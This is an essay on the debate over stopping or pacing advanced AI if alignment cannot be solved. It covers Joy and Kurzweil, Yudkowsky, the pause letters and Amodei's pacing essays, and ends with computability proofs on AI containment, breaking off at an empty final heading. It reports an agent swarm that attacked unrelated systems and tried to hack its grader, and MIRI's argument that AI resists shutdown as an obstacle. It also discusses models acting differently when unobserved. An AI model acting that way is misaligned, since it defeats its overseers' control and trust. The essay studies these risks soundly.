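# Stopping advanced AI if it cannot be made safe, and whether calling AI inevitable makes people passive

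## What it would mean to stop AI, and where the two claims come from

The debate over stopping AI is about whether people should stop developing more capable AI if they cannot make it safe, and whether they could stop if they tried. Technologists have argued about both questions since at least 2000. The debate intensified again in September 2026, when, according to the Associated Press' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), two former safety researchers at Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, publicly raised concerns. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the industry needed to slow down. He warned that unless companies put more time into safeguards, a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year.

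### The basic terms

Companies train an AI model by running a program on large clusters of specialized chips, usually GPUs. The program processes enormous amounts of text and other data and adjusts billions of numbers, called the model's weights, until the output improves. Engineers don't write the model's behavior line by line, and researchers can work out only part of it from the weights afterwards. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. GPT-4 was a frontier model when OpenAI released it in March 2023, but it is now long out of date.

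Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. Most of the difficulty lies in the unchecked behaviour, since a model that behaves well in tests and differently afterwards is not aligned. Solving alignment would not by itself prevent misuse, because a model that helped a terrorist design a weapon would be doing what its user wanted.

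Superintelligence is AI that outperforms humans at virtually all mental tasks. Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, which then does more of that research. The two ideas are usually discussed together because such a loop could take AI from ordinary frontier models to superintelligence too quickly for safety researchers to keep up.

### Five things "shutting AI down" can mean

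The smallest act called "stopping AI" is switching off one running system. An operator ends the program, but the model still exists as a file and can run again a minute later. A company can go further and withdraw a model by no longer offering it to customers. It may restore the model later, and if it has already published the weights, the withdrawal changes little because other people have copies on their computers.

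Ending the training of more capable models is a much larger step, though people could keep using existing ones. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, called for a temporary halt to training models more powerful than GPT-4.

A ban on superintelligence alone would leave companies free to build better models up to some limit. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for such a ban, and 134,015 people have signed it. But the limit is hard to find. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for some twenty years, wrote in TIME in 2023 that a laboratory might cross the critical line without noticing. If he is right, the ban needs a safety margin, and the wider the margin, the closer the ban comes to stopping companies from training more capable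 models at all.

Finally, the phrase can mean ending all AI, including spam filters and chess programs. Hardly anyone in this debate wants that. The signatories of the 2023 letter said they were not asking for a halt to AI development in general. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares even recommend using narrow AI tools to speed up medical research while nobody builds superintelligence. The argument is almost always about training more capable general models or about superintelligence, so the objection that hospitals depend on software applies to almost none of the actual proposals.

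### Stop, pause and pacing

Stopping means ending the development of more capable general AI with no date for resuming. Pausing means halting it for a set time or until a stated condition is met. Pacing means continuing, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up.

A stop in this sense need not last forever. Yudkowsky and Soares write that they would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds, and they reject the choice between "now" and "never" as a false one. A stop and a long pause are therefore more alike than they look. The 2025 statement on superintelligence calls for a ban until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support. Strictly speaking, its signatories want a pause, though it could last beyond their lifetimes. In practice, the policies differ in what happens by default.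 When a six-month pause runs out, work resumes unless somebody objects. Under a pause with conditions, somebody first has to show that the conditions hold, and after a stop somebody has to reopen the whole question.

Pacing is the newest of the three as a policy of a leading company. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough and that companies had to slow the growth of capabilities so that prevention could catch up. In November he proposed principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. StanislavKrym (2026), in the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduces his announcement that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. "Paused" is accurate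 for that one model, but as a policy for AI this is pacing, because Anthropic means to train the model in January and its rivals have not halted.

People disagree about whether pacing is enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) thinks that getting the risk very low will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to buy time and partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. Because a plan like this starts with a pause and may end in pacing, it helps to establish what a proposal would halt, and for how long, before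 judging whether it is a good idea.

### The two claims, and where they meet

The conditional case for stopping is that if nobody can solve alignment, people should stop developing advanced AI, even though they would give up large benefits. The passivity objection is that calling AI inevitable discourages people from acting against catastrophic risk. It is an objection to the inevitability claim, which is that someone will build advanced AI whatever anyone does.

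The two meet because a duty requires an ability. Nobody has a duty to hold back the tide. Philosophers put this as "ought implies can", and applied to AI it gives a short argument:

1. If nobody can align advanced AI, people ought to stop developing it.
2. People have a duty to do only what they can do.
3. People cannot stop the development of advanced AI.
4. So they have no duty to stop it, whether or not anyone can align it.

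The argument is valid, and it leaves open whether alignment can be solved and whether the benefits are worth the danger. Anyone who accepts the third line can grant the rest of the case for stopping and still keep working. This is probably why the inevitability claim is the most common way to set the case aside without answering it.

The weak spot is the word "people", because a single company can stop its own work but cannot stop its rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not get there first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes safe AI is possible. In the same sentence he adds, in parentheses, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". So he accepts a version of the conditional case. But "infeasible" must refer to the whole world,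 while "we would stop" most naturally refers to Anthropic. If only Anthropic stopped, the danger would not end, and how much it fell would depend on how other developers responded.

The passivity objection adds a feedback loop. If people give up trying to stop AI because they hear that nothing can stop it, stopping it gets harder, and the inevitability claim becomes truer as more people believe it. This would be a reason to take care before asserting the claim, but it would not show that the claim is false, because an accurate forecast can dishearten people too.

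### Relinquishment: the exchange of 2000

The exchange that set the pattern began in the April 2000 issue of *Wired* with *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). Bill Joy was a co-founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a large computer maker, so nobody could easily dismiss him as an enemy of technology. He worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building machines at the scale of atoms) and robotics. He argued that the products of these technologies, unlike earlier dangers such as bombs, could copy themselves, so one robot or engineered microbe could become many. The technologies also needed no rare materials or large facilities, so a small group with the right knowledge might cause harm that had once taken a state. He thought computing power would make intelligent machines possible by about 2030.

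Joy rejected escaping into space because it would leave most people behind and the problem might follow those who left. He also rejected defensive shields because he thought they would be about as dangerous as the technologies they guarded against. The only option he saw left was what he called relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons unilaterally, based on the reasoning that such weapons would be hard to create but easy for others to copy.

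Joy wrote that compliance is harder to check when forbidden work is harder to tell apart from legitimate work, and the comparison with 1945 was discouraging. Inspectors could separate military from commercial nuclear technology reasonably well, and instruments could detect the radioactivity from nuclear tests, but the new technologies were entirely commercial. Joy thought verification was a difficult problem but "not an unsolvable" one, and he denied that it was too late to change course.

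Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose forecasts had alarmed Joy, replied that October in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000). He agreed that the dangers were real but disagreed about the remedy. He asked at what level society should relinquish technology, which is close to asking what "shutting down" means. He thought giving up all technology was neither desirable nor feasible. Giving up a whole field was also "untenable" in his view, because nanotechnology was the inevitable result of a trend toward miniaturization that ran through countless separate projects. He argued that a ban would only drive the work underground, leaving it to the least responsible people. He could accept "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a professional rule against building machines able to replicate in the natural environment.

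If a ban on a field fails because reckless people ignore it, a narrow rule can fail for the same reason. The philosopher Max More had noted this problem months earlier in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He granted that narrow rules could reduce accidents among developers willing to follow them, but said that less cautious developers would refuse even these. His first heading was "Relinquishment cannot work". He argued that six billion people would never agree to give up technologies with such large medical and military uses, and that governments had failed to contain even nuclear weapons, which are easier to detect. He thought partial relinquishment would be worse than none because it would disarm the responsible. He also held that humanity could not prevent the rise of non-biological intelligence and should merge with it.

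More also answered Joy's case on the merits. Under a second heading, he called relinquishment unethical because it would prolong disease, aging and death for billions, and he said he would not necessarily favor it even if it improved humanity's odds of survival. Kurzweil, too, argued from the benefits, asking whether anyone would tell cancer patients that their treatments were canceled. So in 2000, the claim that stopping was impossible came with a defense of going ahead, and a reader could test each separately.

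This exchange also contains an earlier version of the passivity objection, but it was aimed at the person raising the alarm. In *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid (2001) worried that the debate Joy had started might be "unintentionally disarming" society with a sense of inescapable gloom, although Joy had said the course could still change. Their deeper complaint was about technological determinism, the belief that technology by itself settles what happens to society, which they found in optimists and pessimists alike. Their best example was genetically modified food. In the late 1990s, supporters and opponents both took its spread for granted. It then met protests in India, legal and political obstacles in Europe and boycotts in Asia, and the industry was soon in retreat. The example shows that people can wrongly take a technology's advance for granted, but not that they are wrong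 about AI.

Joy recalled that reading about nanotechnology in the 1980s had calmed him. The progress seemed "perhaps inevitable", so he felt less pressed to solve problems in the present. This is a small piece of evidence, since it is one man's memory and he was expecting a utopia. Someone who expects a catastrophe may react differently.

### The pause letter and the TIME article of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute and other signatories of an open letter called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers. If the companies did not act quickly, they said, governments should impose a moratorium. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and developers would work with policymakers on regulators,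 audits, liability for harm and the tracking of large stocks of computing power. The letter gathered 31,810 signatures, but the companies did not pause. The signatories also replied briefly to the inevitability claim, arguing that society had held back other technologies, including human cloning, and could do so again.

Yudkowsky declined to sign. In TIME on March 29, he wrote that a six-month pause was better than nothing but far too little. Researchers had needed more than sixty years to reach the AI of 2023, and he thought making superhuman AI safe could reasonably take at least half that long, or about thirty years. He also expected that a first failure with a superhuman system would kill everyone, so no one could learn from it and try again.

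He wanted a moratorium on large training runs that was "indefinite and worldwide", with no exceptions for governments or militaries. States would shut down the large GPU clusters, track every GPU sold, and cap the computing power that anyone could use to train a system. They would lower the cap over the years, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips. In the passage that drew the most attention, he wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a forbidden data center, the others should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

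The TIME article also describes how the inevitability claim influences people inside the industry. Yudkowsky wrote that many researchers believed they were heading for catastrophe but kept going because they thought others would continue even if they quit. He treated this as a collective action problem, in which each person acts sensibly alone but the group gets a result that nobody wants. Individual resignations cannot fix such a problem, but an agreement that binds everyone might, which was why he wanted the rest of humanity to step in.

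Two days later, in a note added to the online copy of the TIME article, he wrote that he did not expect governments to adopt the policy and that he expected everyone to die. But he thought a coalition of nuclear-armed states could still choose to enforce a ban, which he considered "extraordinary" but not "impossible". He thought a plan that needed every country on Earth to sign up voluntarily was impossible.

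## The argument for stopping, premise by premise

Spelled out, the conditional case for stopping has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Companies are building AI far more capable than humans, and they will succeed if they carry on.
2. If that AI is unaligned, it will probably cause a catastrophe that nobody can reverse.
3. Nobody can solve alignment, or nobody will solve it before such AI exists.
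4. The benefits of such AI do not outweigh that risk.
5. People can stop its development.
6. So people should stop it.

Even if all five premises are true, they show only that stopping would be better than carrying on as now. A third option might be better still. The obvious one is pacing, which helps a lot if alignment researchers would otherwise finish slightly too late, but hardly at all if the problem has no solution. How useful a person should expect pacing to be therefore depends on which half of premise 3 they believe.

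### Which premise each camp rejects

Yann LeCun, formerly the chief AI scientist at Meta, rejects premise 1 for today's methods. According to the Greek newspaper To Vima, he has argued that systems based on large language models, the text-predicting programs behind Claude and ChatGPT, will never rival human intelligence. He has compared their intelligence to a cat's. His view was easier to believe two years ago, before the progress that the cryptocurrency pioneer Vitalik Buterin (2026) describes in *Contra Scott on SURA*. Buterin contrasts the chatbots of 2024 with the AI of 2026, which has proved the Riemann hypothesis, until then one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. LeCun may still be right that language models lack something. But premise 1 covers AI of any design, and companies would look for another method if language models stalled.

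*The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit Yudkowsky co-founded, gives the fullest case for premise 2. Yudkowsky and Soares both reviewed it. It argues that an AI that can finish long and difficult tasks has to be good at getting around obstacles. For almost any goal, an operator who tries to switch the AI off or change its goal is an obstacle, and more resources nearly always help. The AI doesn't need to be malicious. MIRI compares it to Stockfish, the top chess program, which captures pieces because captures help it win. The essay argues that a far more capable AI with the wrong goal would compete with people for resources and control, and people would lose. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene.

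Others think this is much too high. The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued that AI might not be so dangerous, and the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) continued the exchange in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. Decker (2026), in *Three Points on AI Safety*, accepts that there is a risk but sees no realistic path to AI killing everyone for at least the next three years. (An AI company sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent.) He thinks leading companies can contain the danger with more monitoring and well-timed delays if their lead is large enough to allow this. If he is right, that is some comfort, but three years is much shorter than the thirty Yudkowsky thought alignment might take.

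Amodei rejects premise 3, because he believes developers can build AI safely. Max More rejected premise 4 in his reply to Joy in 2000.

A newer objection to premise 4 concerns the harm from enforcing a ban. Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, reports that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause in frontier training, and that the brain-implant entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that a training ban would need "an exhaustive surveillance state". A ban could be possible and still do too much harm, though people usually treat this objection as a claim that stopping is impossible. Premise 4 ought therefore to count the harm from enforcement as well as the benefits people give up.

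Some people accept most of the argument but disagree about who should stop first. In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander writes that his first choice is a pause that everyone agrees to, including governments, and his second is a pause among the companies most concerned about alignment. He opposes "SURA", short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", which advises people who think their company is building something that could end the world to quit at once and tell governments and the press why. If agreement fails, he wants to keep open a plan in which the careful companies race ahead and use their lead to work on safety. Buterin objects that this amounts to the same plan that people who simply want to win have, since both have the good guys build dangerous AI first.

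The argument can still hold for someone who rejects a premise, because much weaker forecasts can support it. Suppose someone gives companies a 50% chance of building superhuman AI within ten years, a 40% chance that it is unaligned if they do, and a 50% chance that unaligned AI then causes an irreversible catastrophe. This person thinks alignment will probably succeed, and so rejects premise 3 as written. But these forecasts still imply a 10% chance of catastrophe (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5), and the person still has to decide, under premise 4, whether that risk is worth taking.

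### Three ways to read "if alignment cannot be solved"

Read literally, the condition means that people should stop if someone shows alignment to be impossible. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to stop, and development continues while the question stays open. That burden is nearly impossible to meet, because it requires ruling out every method, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

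Yudkowsky and Soares could not use this version, because they don't believe alignment is impossible. MIRI expects that ways exist in principle to build AI without the defects it describes, but thinks finding them could easily take several generations of researchers. It wants a halt until they are found. The best-known advocates of stopping therefore agree with Amodei that aligned superhuman AI is possible. They disagree with him about how long it will take and whether it can be achieved by trial and error.

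Their own version is that people should stop *until* somebody shows that alignment is solved. This puts the burden of proof on developers, much as a drug company has to show that a medicine is safe before selling it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, states the everyday form of this rule, that anyone building something that might kill everyone needs "a damn good reason" to continue. It is hard to say what would count as showing that alignment is solved. MIRI argues that an AI's behavior when it has no real chance of taking over reveals little about what it would do if it had one. If that is right, no ordinary safety test could settle the matter, and a strict version of the rule would halt development until researchers had a theory they could trust without a full trial.

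A third version is that people should stop because this generation of developers will not solve alignment, even if a later one might. MIRI also makes this argument. It doubts that even a well-funded crash program would work, because too few experts can tell a sound proposal from a fatal one, and many people have strong incentives to oversell their favorites. It points to OpenAI, which announced a team for aligning superintelligence in July 2023 and disbanded it ten months later. The burden of proof is again on the critics, but they can meet it with evidence that exists today, such as plans, budgets and accidents. Developers can also answer the argument by doing better. However, the failings of current developers could justify replacing them rather than stopping, so this version needs the further claim that nobody else could solve alignment in time either.

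The choice between these versions can matter more than any disagreement about the facts. Suppose someone thinks developers have a 60% chance of aligning superhuman AI in time. That person should support continuing if the rule is to stop once alignment looks impossible, but should support stopping if the rule is to stop until alignment is solved. If the decision depends on whether today's developers will fail, the forecast is that they probably won't, but a 40% chance of failure is still worrying.

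### The calls to stop in 2025 and 2026

The Future of Life Institute published the Superintelligence Statement on October 22, 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The statement puts the burden on developers, since its ban would hold until they had won over both scientists and the public. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the first signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher who also signed, denied that the statement was a ban or a moratorium "in the usual sense". He called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers say might cause human extinction.

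The demand for public support goes beyond the conditional case for stopping. Even if everyone agreed that researchers had solved alignment, the signatories would still want the ban to hold until the public consented. The institute also released a poll of 2,000 American adults, in which 64% said either that nobody should ever develop superintelligence or that nobody should until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, while 5% supported the present lack of regulation. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, summed this up as 95% of Americans not wanting a race to superintelligence. That overstates the result, because people who don't support the status quo may be undecided or may want something milder.

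Eleven months later, on September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The 27-year-old researcher had spent three years working on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that Coxon said the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure it was under, though he did not call it fake. He also said that researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He said private companies should not make this decision alone.

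According to Hopkins (2026), in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, Coxon thought the technology could be out of control by the end of 2027, but he wasn't fatalistic. He didn't argue that alignment was impossible, and he was optimistic about coordination and thought agreements between American companies had become more viable. He ended by asking his former colleagues whether they should put their heads down because it was happening anyway, or use the moment to call for different conditions.

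The reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, mattered more for premise 3 than the resignation did. He wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and were not clearly on track to solve it. The percentage is his own judgment, but he was in a good position to know whether a plan existed and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the lack of one. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Amodei, then said he saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Christiano's warning is hard to reconcile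 with Decker's three safe years.

David Krueger, an assistant professor of AI at the University of Montreal, went further than any of them. "We need to stop building more powerful AI now," he told Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Human extinction ‘just a matter of time’*. He welcomed Amodei's call for a slowdown two days earlier, but thought it didn't go far or fast enough. He wanted an immediate international moratorium on frontier development, with no end date. He also accepts premise 5. In June, Krueger (2026), in *Trump’s Anthropic Action Proves International AI Moratorium Is Possible*, had treated the American government's export controls on Anthropic as a sign that a worldwide moratorium could work. By then, others outside the field had also called for a moratorium, as Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* records.

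Geoff Ralston, a former president of the startup accelerator Y Combinator, addressed the people doing the building. Ralston (2026), in *Stop!*, asks every frontier researcher to walk away from recursive self-improvement and general superintelligence, because nobody should take that step without clear evidence that the systems are safe. He then answers the usual objections:

- Nobody knows for sure that AI will take control. But humans dominate chimpanzees because they are smarter, and it would be unthinkable to volunteer for the chimpanzees' position.
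- AI will save lives. Specialized systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, can do that without general superintelligence.
- Stopping may hurt the economy for a while. But companies have only begun to put today's models to use.
- China is close behind. It has at least as much reason to want a pause, and there is little point in winning a race that ends at the edge of a cliff.

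His point about specialized systems is the strongest because it reduces the loss to be weighed in premise 4, though it doesn't show that narrow tools could deliver everything a general system might. His point about China assumes the danger that skeptics dispute. Despite the title of his piece, he asks for a pause, to give people time to work out whether and under what conditions they can safely go on. He doesn't say what evidence would be clear enough to end the pause.

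### Amodei's two essays

Amodei took his slogan from employees of frontier AI companies. In July 2026, 1,386 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to build tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. They wrote that the world lacked such tools and that competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone.

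Amodei's first essay appeared on September 12, four days after Coxon resigned. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but he thought a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could have caused a catastrophe. He said similar but less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including his own.

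He also said he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive or cheat in any significant way. Studying their alignment, he argued, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In 2026 he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He wanted companies to give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, then democratic countries to agree on common standards and limits on the speed of AI development, and finally the United States to seek an agreement with China. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators that access.

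In the second essay, published on November 30, Amodei argued that the risk from AI depends on how people build it and isn't fixed like the odds of a dice roll. He thinks a careful company can lower the risk for everyone by getting companies to compete on safety, which he calls the "Race to the Top". For example, when recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies soon become more interested in the practice. He concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being in front also speeds up the whole field.

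The rest of the second essay outlines a law. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, companies would have to assess risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or using one internally. Government or licensed testers could block training as well as release. Evaluators would work inside the companies, and a waiting period would apply before anyone used a much more capable model to improve the next one. The last principle sets capability thresholds that would stop a company from training or deploying a more capable model without matching gains in safety.

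Amodei suggests that the law require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. It has also delayed its next model, paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and begun moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, multiplies the 14 days by six further generations of models and gets 84 extra days before a takeover. He compares Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometers an hour to 85. The six generations are his guess, but the comparison is fair for anyone who thinks the edge is close and doesn't know where it is. Amodei thinks the dangers are becoming easier to see as models become easier to study.

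### "We would stop"

Amodei's three reasons against stopping are China, the benefits of AI, and his belief that safe AI is possible. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it no longer held that belief. The other two reasons would still apply then, so his promise implies that they aren't sufficient to justify continuing. He therefore can't answer someone who expects alignment to fail by pointing to cancer cures or to China. He has to argue that alignment will succeed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that he asserts this without arguing for it.

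It is also unclear what would set off the promise. If "possible" means possible in principle, then MIRI agrees with him, and Anthropic could keep building in a world where MIRI is right about everything else. Hubinger's admission wouldn't trigger it either, because a company without a plan can still believe that a plan exists. To have any force, the promise would have to be about whether Anthropic can make a particular model safe before training it. Amodei doesn't say that, and he leaves other things open as well:

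- what evidence would change his mind, and by when it would have to arrive;
- who decides, since "we" could be Amodei, the board or the alignment team;
- whether stopping means no more training, or also withdrawing the models already on sale;
- what would allow the company to start again.

These gaps matter because the evidence will probably be ambiguous. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, favors a pause in which one company stops training more capable models, moves its staff to alignment and products, and resumes if nobody follows. He warns that companies seldom act on ambiguous evidence, even when they have promised to. He was writing about evidence of rivals' intentions, but evidence that alignment is failing would be no clearer, and companies would be under enormous pressure to read it hopefully. Anthropic now has public shareholders too. Parekh notes that its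 shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news of the waiting period. They would hardly rise on news of an indefinite stop.

Leaving the test open has some merit, because nobody knows what the decisive evidence will look like, and a company with a fixed test will be tempted to train its models to pass it. But a rough test would be better than none. For instance, Anthropic could promise not to train any model able to do its researchers' work unsupervised until outside evaluators confirm that they can tell when such a model behaves differently when it isn't being observed.

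Amodei's proposed law comes close to this. Its thresholds would stop a company at each level of capability until its safety work caught up, permanently if it never did. The developer would bear the burden, and outsiders could enforce it. His promise about Anthropic, by contrast, leaves the decision to the company and lets it continue for as long as it still believes. So he wants the law to require more of his industry than he has promised for his own company in the meantime. He would reply that a company bound alone falls behind rivals that aren't. That is a serious reason to want the law quickly, but it doesn't explain why the promise has no test.

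His position on pausing is also in tension with his company's. In June 2026 Anthropic suggested a "global coordination mechanism" to slow or pause development, loosely modeled on missile treaties, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, did not think the suggestion was genuine. Anthropic can want the option to pause without wanting a pause today. But wanting that option is harder to reconcile with the claim that a pause is infeasible, because the option would then be useless.

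### Who should decide

Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, thinks the first problem is that a chief executive is answering these questions at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he accepts that Amodei is sincere and agrees with him that commercial incentives push companies into a race to the bottom. But he writes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public", and he thinks Amodei's proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic. In the newsletter introducing the article, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he adds that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest cannot be aligned, and that nobody can rely on the AI industry to restrain itself.

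Karpf's main example is the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks let supervisors in because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, so he argues that an evaluator earning a fifth of an employee's salary would eventually apply for a job there. Evaluators paid properly by the industry's own funders would be no more independent. He expects something like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to check the energy company Enron.

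Karpf was writing about the first essay, in which Amodei had already called on governments to require evaluators at other companies. The second essay goes further toward answering Karpf's objection, because it proposes giving government or licensed testers the power to block a model. The complaint that a company is drafting the rules for its own industry remains, and until a law passes, Anthropic can revoke all its voluntary commitments.

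This bears on who should judge the premises, but it doesn't show whether development should stop, since a self-interested man can be right. Companies have most of the evidence about premise 3, so any outside body would need access to their models and training records to check whether alignment is on track. They have no such advantage on premise 4, because knowing how to train a model doesn't qualify anyone to decide how much risk everybody else should bear. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) would have the pace decided by a citizens' assembly that is representative of humanity and independent of both the companies and national governments.

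## What would show that alignment cannot be solved

Whoever decides whether to stop AI, be it a company or a citizens' assembly, needs to know what failure would look like. People use "alignment cannot be solved" for three different claims:

- Alignment is impossible in principle. No method would work, however long researchers looked for one.
- Alignment is impossible in time. A method exists, but researchers won't find it before somebody builds superintelligence.
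- Alignment is impossible to confirm. Developers might build an aligned superintelligence, but nobody could tell it apart from one that was only behaving well for now.

People have a reason to stop developing advanced AI forever only if alignment is impossible in principle. If researchers just need more time, people should stop until the research catches up. If the problem is that nobody can confirm a system is aligned, the pause should last until somebody invents a good enough test.

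Whether alignment can be solved in time also depends on what people do. If it needs another ten years of research and superintelligence is five years away, a five-year halt would close the gap, provided the research can continue without stronger models. MIRI's warning of catastrophe concerns AI built this decade, so it is a claim about whether alignment can be solved in time.

### The proof that nobody can check every program

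The best-known argument that alignment is impossible in principle comes from computability theory, the study of what computer programs can and cannot work out. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually finish or run forever. Suppose a perfect halting checker existed. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on itself, loops forever if the checker predicts that it will finish, and finishes if the checker predicts that it will loop. The checker would be wrong either way, so no perfect checker can exist.

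Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which a journal published in 2021, turned this into a result about dangerous AI. They imagined a checker that takes any program and its input and always answers correctly whether running it would harm humans. Their proof that no such checker exists has five steps:

1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a new program that first runs T on I, sealed off so that T itself can't hurt anyone, and then runs a routine that harms humans.
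3. If T finishes, the new program harms humans. If T runs forever, the new program never reaches the harmful routine and harms nobody.
4. So a perfect harm checker, applied to the new program, would reveal whether T finishes.
5. No program can do that for every T and I, so there is no perfect harm checker.

They then assume that a superintelligence can run any program and takes the state of the world as its input. They define containing it as blocking it whenever it would do harm and letting it run otherwise. That requires a perfect harm checker, so strict containment is impossible.

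Rice's theorem, from the early 1950s, is more general. It rules out any procedure that can decide, for all programs, whether what a program computes has a given non-trivial property, meaning one that some programs have and others don't. Alfonseca and colleagues apply the theorem to harming humans and even to being superintelligent, and conclude that people may not know when superintelligence has arrived. This is a little loose, because Rice's theorem concerns the outputs that a program gives for its inputs, and whether an output hurts anyone also depends on what the computer controls. The halting proof avoids this gap by assuming a routine that does harm.

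### What the proof leaves open

The proof doesn't rule out building one program that developers can check, and they need to do only that, not check every possible program.

Suppose a hospital drug pump runs two programs. The inner program, however complicated, calculates the dose. The outer program waits one second for the result, delivers nothing if none arrives, and reduces any dose above 10 milligrams to 10. Nobody has a general way to predict what the inner program will compute, or whether it would ever finish. But an engineer can prove that the pump never delivers more than 10 milligrams at a time, as long as the inner program can't rewrite the outer one.

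The proof rules out a checker that is always right, but a checker could still approve only programs it can prove harmless and reject the rest. It would reject some harmless programs too, but a regulator might gladly accept that.

The result applies to phone apps as much as to superintelligence, and Alfonseca and colleagues point out that people already run billions of programs without any formal guarantee of safety.

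They also anticipated the reply about restricted programs. They write that engineers do prove that software for tasks such as train scheduling behaves correctly, but only by limiting the programs and inputs. A superintelligence that helped with epidemics, poverty or climate change would need the whole world as its input. This is a fair point about usefulness, since the pump is safe partly because it can do so little, but it is an engineering judgment that the theorem doesn't establish.

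Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of AI safety, told the writer of a Scientific American opinion piece that nothing in the real world is perfect, only "good enough" or "not good enough". The computability results rule out perfection, but they don't establish whether developers can get the chance of disaster down to one in ten or one in a billion, which people deciding whether to stop would want to know.

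### Yampolskiy's broader argument

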